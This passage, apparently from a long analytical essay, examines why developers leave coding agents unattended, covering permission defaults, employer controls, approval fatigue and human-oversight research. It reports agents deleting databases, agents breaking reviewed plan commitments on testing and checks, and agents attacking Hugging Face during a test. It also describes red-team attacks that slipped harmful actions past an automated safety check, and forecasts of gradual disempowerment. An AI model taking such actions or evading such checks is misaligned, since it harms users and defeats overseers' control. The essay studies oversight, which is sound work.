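Users may also have good reasons to value agents that task time doesn't capture, such as reduced effort. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Making a task less tiring benefits the person doing it, even if the task takes just as long. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, though the answers varied widely and nobody had to pay.

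Agents also let people work on several tasks at once, a benefit that matters more for unattended use. If an agent takes two hours over a task that a developer could do in one, a trial that times single tasks may record a slowdown, even if the developer spent only ten minutes giving instructions and the rest of the time on something else. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated that they completed the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, partly because staff used agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. It also concludes that its trials may understate the benefit of running agents in parallel.

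Some of the extra output also appears to have value. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that researchers' effective output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful because lines have increased so much faster than releases. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

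A later study measured results instead of code. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's staff are also unusually skilled with agents, so a typical company may gain much less. Still, this is good evidence that heavy use of AI can deliver value as well as more output.

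### How overestimating value affects unattended use

If people overestimate the value of agents' work, they will also overestimate the cost of watching it. The earlier example assumed that a success was worth $200. With an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, watching one task instead of starting another cost $165 and saved $18.

Suppose a success is really worth only $40, because the feature is rarely used and colleagues spend time reviewing and repairing it. Another unattended task then yields an average of $13 ($38 from successes minus $25 from failures), which is less than careful supervision saves. The user should watch the agent, but will leave it alone as long as they believe a success is worth $200. This can happen even if the user knows the agent's error rate, which hasn't changed. Unattended use can therefore exceed what either the agent's reliability or the value of its work would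 justify.

None of the studies shows how often this happens, because none measures the delivered value of unattended and supervised runs separately. Users may also be right to value a run more than its output suggests if it spares them a tedious job. But when they do overvalue a run, the error is hard for them to correct. The owner of a deleted database eventually finds out that something went wrong, whereas a feature that nobody needed looks like a success to the person who asked for it, and someone else spends the hours reviewing it.

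## Who sets the level of autonomy: users, vendors, employers or regulators?

Even people who overvalue an agent's work can't leave it unattended until they or someone else turns off its permission prompts. Vendors choose the default setting, and employers can change or lock it. If these choices explain unattended use, autonomy should follow the settings more closely than it follows users' opinions of the agent.

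### How strong are defaults?

The standard evidence on defaults comes from retirement saving. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that offered its staff a 401(k), a retirement account with tax advantages. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up for it. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their salary into a low-risk money market fund. They could opt out or change the rate and the fund at any time. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this made almost no difference to how many people joined.

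Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of those hired before the change took part, compared with 86% of those hired after it. The default also affected how people saved. Of the newer group, 61% kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had. Some of the newer group would probably have saved more without the default. If the default had brought in only people who wouldn't otherwise have joined, about 53% of the group would have contributed 3%, but 65% did.

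Madrian and Shea think people kept the default partly because they put off a complicated decision and partly because they took the default as advice from the company. Both could apply to an agent's settings. For example, a developer may assume that the vendor has checked that the starting mode is safe. Higher earners, who had more at stake, were less likely to keep the default. About 74% of employees earning under $20,000 kept it, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000.

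A default can also change participation much more than it changes the outcome. Participants hired before the change contributed an average of 7.4% of their pay, and those hired after it contributed 4.4%. Multiplying by the participation rates gives average contributions of 2.7% and 3.8% of pay across all employees, so participation more than doubled while saving rose by about 1.1% of pay. The long-run effect seems to be even smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues analysed nine such plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income, because people often change jobs and withdraw much of the money when they leave.

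Unlike a pension default, a permission default that asks for approval reminds users dozens of times a day that it exists, and some of Claude Code's prompts now offer a switch to auto mode. Many users left the old default, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users have little reason to reconsider a default that doesn't ask, so more of them will probably keep the new one, whatever they think of the agent.

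### The new default in Claude Code

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though they might be asked once about switching.

Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, but on 23 September its documentation still listed manual approval as their starting mode. On 22 October the company said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on individual and team plans. It said it would email enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

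Runs that a script starts without an interactive session are exempt from the new default and still begin in manual mode, so anyone who schedules an agent overnight has to decide in advance what it may do. The permissions on such jobs are therefore better evidence of their owners' judgment than the mode of an ordinary session now is.

### What a new default hides

Suppose that 30 of 100 users had turned off the prompts when they were on by default, and that 10 turn them back on after the default changes to off. The share working without prompts rises from 30% to 90%, though nobody has changed their opinion of the agent, because the other 60 keep whatever setting they are given. Before the change, a session without prompts meant that the user or an employer had turned them off, but now it may mean only that nobody has turned them back on.

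This means that Anthropic's earlier figures on auto-approval can't be extended past 14 August to show a trend in trust. The informative users are now those who go back to manual approval. Anthropic is well placed to study them because, according to its study of autonomy, it can link Claude Code requests across sessions. It could see whether people returned to manual mode at once, which would suggest a general preference for control, or only after the agent had done some damage.

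*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. This figure can easily mislead. The article appeared a week before auto mode became the default, so it presumably compares people who had opted in with people who hadn't, and those who opted in may have had longer jobs. Removing prompts also automatically lengthens the time between interruptions, since each prompt is an interruption.

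Comparing team plans with enterprise plans would be a better test here too. If the share of sessions without prompts jumped in mid-August only on team plans, the default caused the jump. Anthropic hasn't published this comparison.

Even a clear jump would not show why the vendor changed the setting. Anthropic cited its experiment with dangerous commands, which concerns the reliability of the check rather than of the agent. It also argued for the change on grounds of usefulness, because longer uninterrupted runs get more work done, and pointed to the many users who had already found ways around the prompts. The new default can therefore explain when autonomy rose for most users, but it was itself partly a response to what a large minority were already doing.

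### Do other vendors make the same choice?

Cursor made the change earlier. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, a mode with an automated reviewer became the recommended default on 29 May 2026. A week before, the company had closed its "Ask Every Time" mode to new users. They can get the same behavior only by choosing a mode that runs pre-approved commands and leaving the list empty.

Microsoft and OpenAI leave approvals to the user by default. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual permissions as the default for GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code. In Codex, approval prompts go to the user by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, adds that desktop app users must enable automatic review or full access in the settings before either option appears in the menu.

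| Product | What the agent does unasked by default | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individual and team plans | Most actions that pass the check | An AI model, which blocks risky actions |
| Claude Code, enterprise plans in September 2026 | Reads files | The user |
| Cursor on the user's computer | Pre-approved commands, and others inside a sandbox | An AI model, then the user |
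| Codex | Edits files in the project and runs routine commands | The user |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Common read-only commands | The user |

Even products that require user approval by default differ in how many actions need it. Codex can build a whole feature without prompting the user for approval, provided it stays inside the project and doesn't access the internet.

Cursor and Copilot both offer Anthropic's models, so the same model can start with different amounts of freedom in different products. The model's error rate can't explain this difference, but the damage an agent could do explains some of it. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on its own machine. In VS Code, a session that works on a separate copy of the code always runs with everything allowed, while a session in the user's own copy starts with manual permissions. In terms of the break-even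 rule, vendors are responding to *L*, the loss from an uncaught failure, at least as much as to the chance of one.

The word "default" can also mislead. Techzine reported in June 2026 that a new version of VS Code "enables Autopilot by default for all users". In Autopilot mode, the agent approves its own actions and keeps going until it judges the task complete. According to Microsoft's manual, users have to select this mode and confirm a warning the first time, so the update probably made Autopilot available to everyone without turning it on.

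Vendors can also change a setting that users have chosen. In *Run mode not respected*, a post on Cursor's forum, Boudreaux complained that the prompt for approving a single command included a pre-ticked checkbox that switched the agent to automatic review from then on. Cursor replied that this was an "intentional nudge" but accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, another forum user reported changing the setting back at least ten times. This user first noticed the problem when the agent began running commands without approval, including one that deleted a database.

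Cursor's staff replied that automatic review is safer for most people, who click "Run" on every command without thinking. They may be right, and two complaints don't show how many people switched by accident. But a usage log would record each of these switches as the user's decision to grant more autonomy, so some of the apparent growth in trust may come from people who ticked a box without reading it.

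### What do employers forbid and encourage?

Employers can override the vendor's defaults and the user's choices. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to stop Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code from skipping permission prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). Anthropic lets administrators choose the starting mode or remove auto mode, and Cursor lets them decide which modes staff can select.

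These controls restrict autonomy more effectively than they impose it. Staff can't select auto mode in Claude Code once an administrator has removed it, but they can still go back to approving each action if their employer makes auto mode the default.

It is harder to say how many employers use these controls. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 60% of respondents blocked unapproved system changes, but they may have chosen to do so themselves or kept the product's default settings, rather than followed an employer's rule. Half of the respondents who worked with a single agent used Claude Code, which still asked for approval by default at the time. Among full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and the hidden parts of an application, 63% disagreed that their employer's IT or security policy was a barrier to using agents, but some of them probably work under rules they don't find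 burdensome.

Vorwerck's three companies show how restrictions and encouragement can combine. Anthropic chose them as success stories, so they illustrate how employers decide but not how often things go well. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts and wanted to save time, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip the prompts altogether. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a compromise, a tool in which a small AI model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

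Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. It also encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating the most repetitive parts of their jobs. In a usage record, the new default could look like hundreds of people choosing to give agents more autonomy, even though a single administrator changed the setting. Researchers who count these as independent decisions will be far too confident about what users want.

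Other companies push harder. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a basic expectation, that it would count in performance reviews, and that teams had to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more people. Requiring staff to use AI doesn't require them to leave it unwatched, but if a manager expects more output from the same number of people, each user gives up more by spending an hour watching an agent. This is the same trade-off as in the usefulness explanation, except that the employer has decided how valuable the extra output is.

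Employers also influence who is held responsible for a mistake. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", and Cursor describes its mode without any checks as one for people who accept the risk. Outsiders usually hold the company responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

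A company can pass some of this risk to an insurer, but insurers have begun to limit what they cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. A company whose policy includes such a clause bears more of the loss itself, so under the break-even rule it has a reason to require more supervision. Insurers could also make human approval a condition of cover, much as they ask for burglar alarms. It is unknown whether terms like these have changed anybody's permission settings.

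### Less authority in production

Vendors, employers and users mostly agree that agents should have less freedom in production systems, the live software and databases that customers depend on. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Microsoft recommends that a person approve the agent's actions for production incidents and security alerts, but would let it act alone on test systems, daily health checks and cost reports.

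The product enforces some of this caution. An overall setting limits how much autonomy any task can have, and by default it requires a person to approve each change. Access is controlled separately, so an agent with permission to act alone still can't restart a server it has no access to, and has to ask a person for temporary rights. A company can therefore limit what its agents do in production by withholding the passwords, even if an employee has turned off every approval prompt.

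Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then give it autonomy over the kinds of action they consistently approve. This policy comes close to making autonomy follow reliability, but it requires little evidence. An agent that handles five incidents a week makes 20 proposals in four weeks. Even if all 20 are good, the customer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. An error rate of 14% may be tolerable for restarting a test server but not for changing a payment system.

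Users set similar limits without being told to. Kunsman normally works in auto mode but checks each command when an agent is working on live infrastructure, a choice Kunsman explained as weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's work, and reads every comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages.

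The agent is the same on both sides of these lines. Kunsman thinks its mistakes are more serious in production, not more frequent. This fits the break-even rule better than a simple version of either explanation. All three people also changed the setting when they thought the stakes required it, which shows the limits of defaults. But they are experienced users whom Anthropic selected for an article, and Madrian and Shea's results suggest that people with less at stake are more likely to leave a setting alone.

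### Why a regulator decides for self-driving cars

No regulator chooses the permission mode of a coding agent. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, but ordinary software development isn't on the list. By contrast, a company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles before it can run cars there without a driver, and the state can withdraw or narrow that permission.

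California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), along with the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

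The state took away Waymo's access to the freeways because of one kind of failure there. Waymo would have kept that access if the state had judged it on average reliability. The state let the cars continue on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Companies narrow the authority of production systems in the same way, but neither the user nor the vendor could refuse the state's restriction.

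Cars with partial automation are a closer match for a coding agent in auto mode. They steer and control their speed, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. Drivers need no special permit to use them, and many treat them as more capable than they are. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three such systems, none of which was self-driving. Among them, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The gap between brands may reflect their design and marketing, although the brands may also attract different buyers.

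The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 reported crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in 2024. In 211 of them, the car hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes show that requiring drivers to pay attention did not make all of them do so, though the count doesn't give a crash rate. During the investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's checks on the driver. Vendors of coding agents have no comparable duty to check whether the person responsible for an agent is watching it.

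One reason for the difference is that a car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with it, whereas a coding agent's mistakes mostly harm its user, the user's employer and their customers, who can partly protect themselves through contracts. Agents can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

Waymo had to satisfy the state before it carried passengers without a driver, while Anthropic gave individual users and teams a week's notice that Claude Code would stop asking them to approve routine actions. Anthropic's approach lets a vendor replace a poor safeguard quickly, but no outsider has to agree that the replacement is better.

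California could act within days partly because driverless cars fail in public, where the highway patrol can see them. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated and partially automated driving. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with its mileage to check its claim to be safer than human drivers. But nobody has to report that an AI agent deleted a database, and only the vendors know how many runs went well. A regulator that wanted to limit unattended agents based on their record would first have to collect data on their failures and successful runs.

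## When does human oversight erode?

A permission prompt lets a person stop an agent's action, and an employer or regulator may count that as human oversight. But the prompt doesn't protect anyone if the person doesn't notice that the action is dangerous. When Anthropic tested this in 2026, people approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

### Approving dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

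The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. But people who approve everything unread reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may make up more of the late group, which could explain some of the decline.

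These results suggest that having a person review whatever the automated check lets through would add little. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers blocked six of those, or 5%. They blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Six is a small number, but the commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

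Anthropic published these results to justify a new default in a product it sells. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a developer whose database is at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful than normal. A developer would need more than six times the testers' detection rate to match the check, so these limits probably don't reverse the ranking, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of the detection rate in any real team.

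The 89% also depends on which commands the study used. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the check by inserting synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A vendor can improve a check for all its users at once, which nobody can do for human attention. But any attack that still gets through can work against all of those users.

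### Approval habits and harm in real use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect checker would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were harmless. Anthropic contrasts this figure with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. But rejecting a plan is often a request for a revision, and few people want to discuss a single file edit. The contrast is therefore better evidence that people read plans than that they approve commands without reading them.

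The experiment supports the second claim more directly. After 50 prompts, testers refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, barely more than the 3% of all commands that real users refuse. Testers and real users differ, but a tester who refused occasional prompts at random, without reading them, would have done about as well.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had an AI model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that allowed it to use their data. The model scored how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

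These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm is in either mode. Suppose the safety system flags one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto-mode sessions would be flagged and contain serious unrequested harm, so the ranking would reverse. People who chose auto mode may also have worked on different tasks or given better instructions. And if the grading model tended to miss the same kinds of harm as the automated check, it would have missed some of the harm that the check let through.

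In the flagged sessions, manual approval failed to prevent some serious harm during ordinary work. We can't tell how often a person could have stopped it, because a manual session may have rules that let some commands run without asking for approval.

### Why do people stop watching a steady machine?

Psychologists found the same weakness in people who monitor aircraft systems. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any that it missed.

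Some participants used a system that caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For the rest, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. A good record can't fully explain this difference, because some people in the constant group had a system that performed poorly throughout.

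A likely explanation is that people direct their limited attention to where they expect to learn something. They have more reason to keep checking a machine whose performance changes than one that seems to confirm what they already believe about it. People may therefore be least likely to catch the rare failures of the agent with the most consistent results. A long run of harmless permission prompts is also very steady, so complacency about the agent, and not only fatigue from the prompts, may explain some of the testers' decline.

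When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or variable. They could monitor it but stopped when they had other work. This connects complacency with usefulness for agents, because the main gain from an unattended agent is that its user can do something else, and having something else to do also made participants miss failures in the simulator.

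Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. This bias affected teams as well as individuals. Reminding developers to read every prompt, or adding a second person to approve them, is therefore unlikely to help much.

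However, this research is mostly about noticing a failure as it happens. A developer who reads an agent's code the next morning can take as long as necessary and, unlike a warning light, the code doesn't disappear after a few seconds.

Complacency also does the most damage where oversight used to be good, so losing a careful code review is a much bigger risk than losing an approval prompt that nobody reads. Suppose an agent fails in 500 of 10,000 runs and its user catches 60% of the failures, leaving 200 uncaught. A better agent fails in only 250 runs, but the user relaxes and catches 10% of the failures, leaving 225 uncaught. If the user had caught only 13.6% of the first agent's failures, 432 would have gone uncaught, and switching to the better agent would reduce that to 250 even if the user stopped checking altogether. Halving the failure rate can lead to more uncaught failures only if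 the user was catching more than half of them before.

### Do code reviewers become less careful?

Most teams expect to catch an agent's mistakes in code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, in *Habituation at the Gate*. The 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025, and the pull requests came mostly from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor.

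| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Agents had also not started to submit smaller changes.

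Because approvals rose as comments fell, Yu and colleagues think reviewers became less careful mainly out of habit. They argue that reviewers who had only become more confident in the agents would have approved more code but inspected it as thoroughly as before. This argument is weak because comments don't measure inspection. A reviewer who reads good code closely may find nothing to say about it, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

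Another of the study's results is harder to explain by improvements in the agents. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date had almost no effect after accounting for experience. If the agents had improved, new reviewers should also have approved more of the later pull requests. But reviewers gain experience over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, and some reviewers may have learned which jobs to give an agent. The study also has no direct measure of code quality, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

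*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second study of the same reviewers, analysed the wording of about 10,000 comments. It found no consistent decline in the variety of words, technical detail or requests for action. Reviewers who had stopped thinking might have written vaguer or more repetitive comments, so this is slight evidence that they were still thinking, although somebody who skims a file can still write a precise comment about the one problem they happen to see.

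Even at the end, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals, compared with 97% of answers to permission prompts. Code review may have weakened in these projects, but it was still much more than a formality.

### Is oversight disappearing or moving?

As manual approval declines, people may be giving up oversight, or they may be shifting from approving single actions to reviewing plans, interrupting the agent and checking finished work. Several findings support the second explanation. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, and users reject many plans. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also listed things the agent must never delete before it started work.

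Moving oversight to the end of a task does little harm if the earlier checks caught few failures. Suppose permission prompts catch 13.6% of failures and a review of the finished work catches half of the rest, for a total of 56.8%. Without the prompts, the review would have to catch 56.8% instead of half to match that total. People may be able to do this if they use the time they used to spend answering prompts to review the work.

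Reviewing code at the end works only for failures that are still visible and repairable by then. It can't bring back a password file that the agent has sent to an outside server. The developers who often approved actions without a close look were therefore exposed to this kind of harm, even though they reviewed code carefully.

Plan review comes early enough to prevent such actions, but it can become automatic too. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or just approved them. One said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, while a third barely reviewed the code because the plan had already shown what to expect. Each of the last two had a reason to do one check quickly, but if one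 approved a team's plans and the other approved its code, the team would have almost no oversight.

An agent may also depart from a plan that someone has reviewed carefully. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review one plan in the usual plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another in WAYPOINT, a tool that displays the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on each one. Agents then carried out all the plans without supervision. They followed 11 of the 18 assessable commitments that developers had added in the usual mode, and 31 of the 33 added in WAYPOINT. Most of the broken commitments concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages, which would have made the agents' work easier to check.

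The sets of commitments are small and differ between the two tools. But all 32 results passed the researchers' tests, including one that left out the planned web and mobile parts of the feature. Someone using those tests as the final check would have accepted that result as complete.

Better plan review also took more than twice as long, averaging 18.0 minutes for review and revision in WAYPOINT and 8.2 in the usual mode. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan alone, although they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. Their extra confidence may still have been reasonable, because the agents kept more of the commitments. But a good oversight tool can lead people to grant more autonomy without understanding the work any better.

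The second reading also assumes that people have enough time for the checks they move to. In the GitHub data, developers who adopted all three kinds of AI tool produced about 2.5 times as many pull requests. If a team spends 50 hours a month on review, going from 100 pull requests to 250 cuts the average time for each from 30 minutes to 12. This can happen without anyone deciding to trust agents more, and the team's approval records would look as complete as before.

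### How better agents can cause more failures

Even if people grant more autonomy only when agents become more reliable, the number of failures can rise. Suppose people start 1 million unattended runs a year and 2% fail, which is 20,000 failures. If the failure rate then falls to 1% and people respond by starting 4 million runs a year, there will be 40,000 failures. The number of failures rises whenever the number of runs grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls by.

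Weaker checking further increases the number of uncaught failures. If total failures rose from 20,000 to 40,000 while the share people caught fell from half to a quarter, uncaught failures would rise from 10,000 to 30,000.

The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls if usage grows fast enough. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If each user started as many runs as before, the failure rate would have had to fall by more than four-fifths to keep the number of failures from rising. No published figures show how many of those runs were unattended or how many failed, so the actual change is unknown.

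More failures don't necessarily make people worse off. In the example, successful runs roughly quadruple, from 980,000 to 3.96 million, while failures double. A user who gets the benefits and suffers the failures may be very happy with that. But someone whose personal data an agent leaks gets none of the benefits, and the total number of leaks matters more to outsiders than the rate per run. If one failure in 10,000 is catastrophic, catastrophes rise from two a year to four.

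Users and outsiders can therefore disagree about whether agents are becoming safer, even if both have accurate figures, because a user sees that each run is half as likely to fail while an insurer or regulator sees twice as many failures in total.

### Will competition weaken oversight?

Whether oversight keeps eroding depends partly on what happens to organisations that maintain it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the spread of AI where mistakes could have serious consequences. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could not safely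 let them learn from mistakes on the road. On this view, organisations trust an AI system with important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the person would approve actions without checking them or a less safe competitor would win. They expect organisations to use other controls instead, such as audits, limited access rights, reversible actions and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They predict that market forces will drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

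*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that market forces will erode human oversight. As AI makes better and faster decisions, it argues, firms that keep strict oversight will fall behind those that give up control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. AI will also do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow. Firms and workers who expect a task to be automated will stop investing in the human skills for it, so fewer people will be able to judge the AI's work. The paper covers the economy, culture and government, and warns that humans could permanently lose influence over all three.

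Both forecasts imply that step-by-step approval will decline, so that decline can't show which is right. They differ on whether a firm that drops its other controls bears the consequences of the resulting failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to the bottom on safety have been common when companies could pass the costs of accidents on to others, as in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Regulation ended those races by making companies bear the costs. In self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

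Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a given harm. Coding agents can cause both easily traced and hard-to-trace harm. A company that loses its database overnight knows what happened and has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. If an agent writes code with a security hole that criminals exploit a year later, customers bear much of the harm and may never learn that an agent wrote the code. Market forces should therefore protect companies' own databases better than their customers' data.

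The evidence so far supports each forecast in part. Companies still limit what agents can do in production systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new technology spreads slowly because people and organisations have to change how they work, and this has slowed unattended coding much less. A developer can turn off approval prompts in seconds, and a vendor can do it for many customers with a week's notice.

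Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if firms with less oversight perform better. The evidence doesn't clearly show this yet, since firms that adopted coding agents produced more pull requests but did not clearly complete more work. Firms could still drop oversight because they believe their competitors gain from doing so. The pressure would then come from perceived usefulness and could last for some time even if the actual gains were small.

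Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a trend may slow down, split or reverse. California's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways was one such reversal. But people resist what they can see, and approval records look the same whether the reviewer read the request carefully or not at all. These responses make a smooth decline in oversight less likely, but Jedlička's argument leaves unclear whether resistance would come before or after a major failure.

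Kapoor and Narayanan later limited their own argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that slow diffusion gives them reason to expect gradual effects on jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For that risk they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Much the same applies to an individual who leaves an agent unattended, since no organisation has to change its procedures first. Slow adoption by companies therefore gives little protection against failures on developers' own machines, where protection has to come from backups, sandboxes and limited access rights.

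In software, human approval of routine actions will most likely keep declining whichever forecast is right. Restrictions on production systems should last longer, because failures there are visible and expensive for the system's owner. The future of finished-code review is the least certain, because it depends on whether companies hire enough reviewers or build good enough automated checks to keep up with agents' output.

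### Early signs

Researchers could detect a decline in oversight before it leads to a major failure, and several of the relevant measures already have published baselines. Each explanation of unattended use predicts a different pattern.

| Early sign | If use follows reliability | If use follows usefulness | If use follows defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that start in bypass mode (25% in June 2026) | Rise most with models whose error rates fell most | Rise most among people with many tasks waiting | Change when a product or employer changes the setting |
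| Plans that users reject (39%) | Fall only if plans improve | Fall as users get busier, even if plans stay the same | Change when the product presents plans differently |
| Planted dangerous commands that people catch (13.6%) | Fall only as real failures become rarer | Fall even if real failures are as common as before | Fall to zero where the product no longer asks |
| Code merged without human review | Rises where such code needs few repairs later | Rises where output grows faster than review time | Rises when a project stops requiring review |
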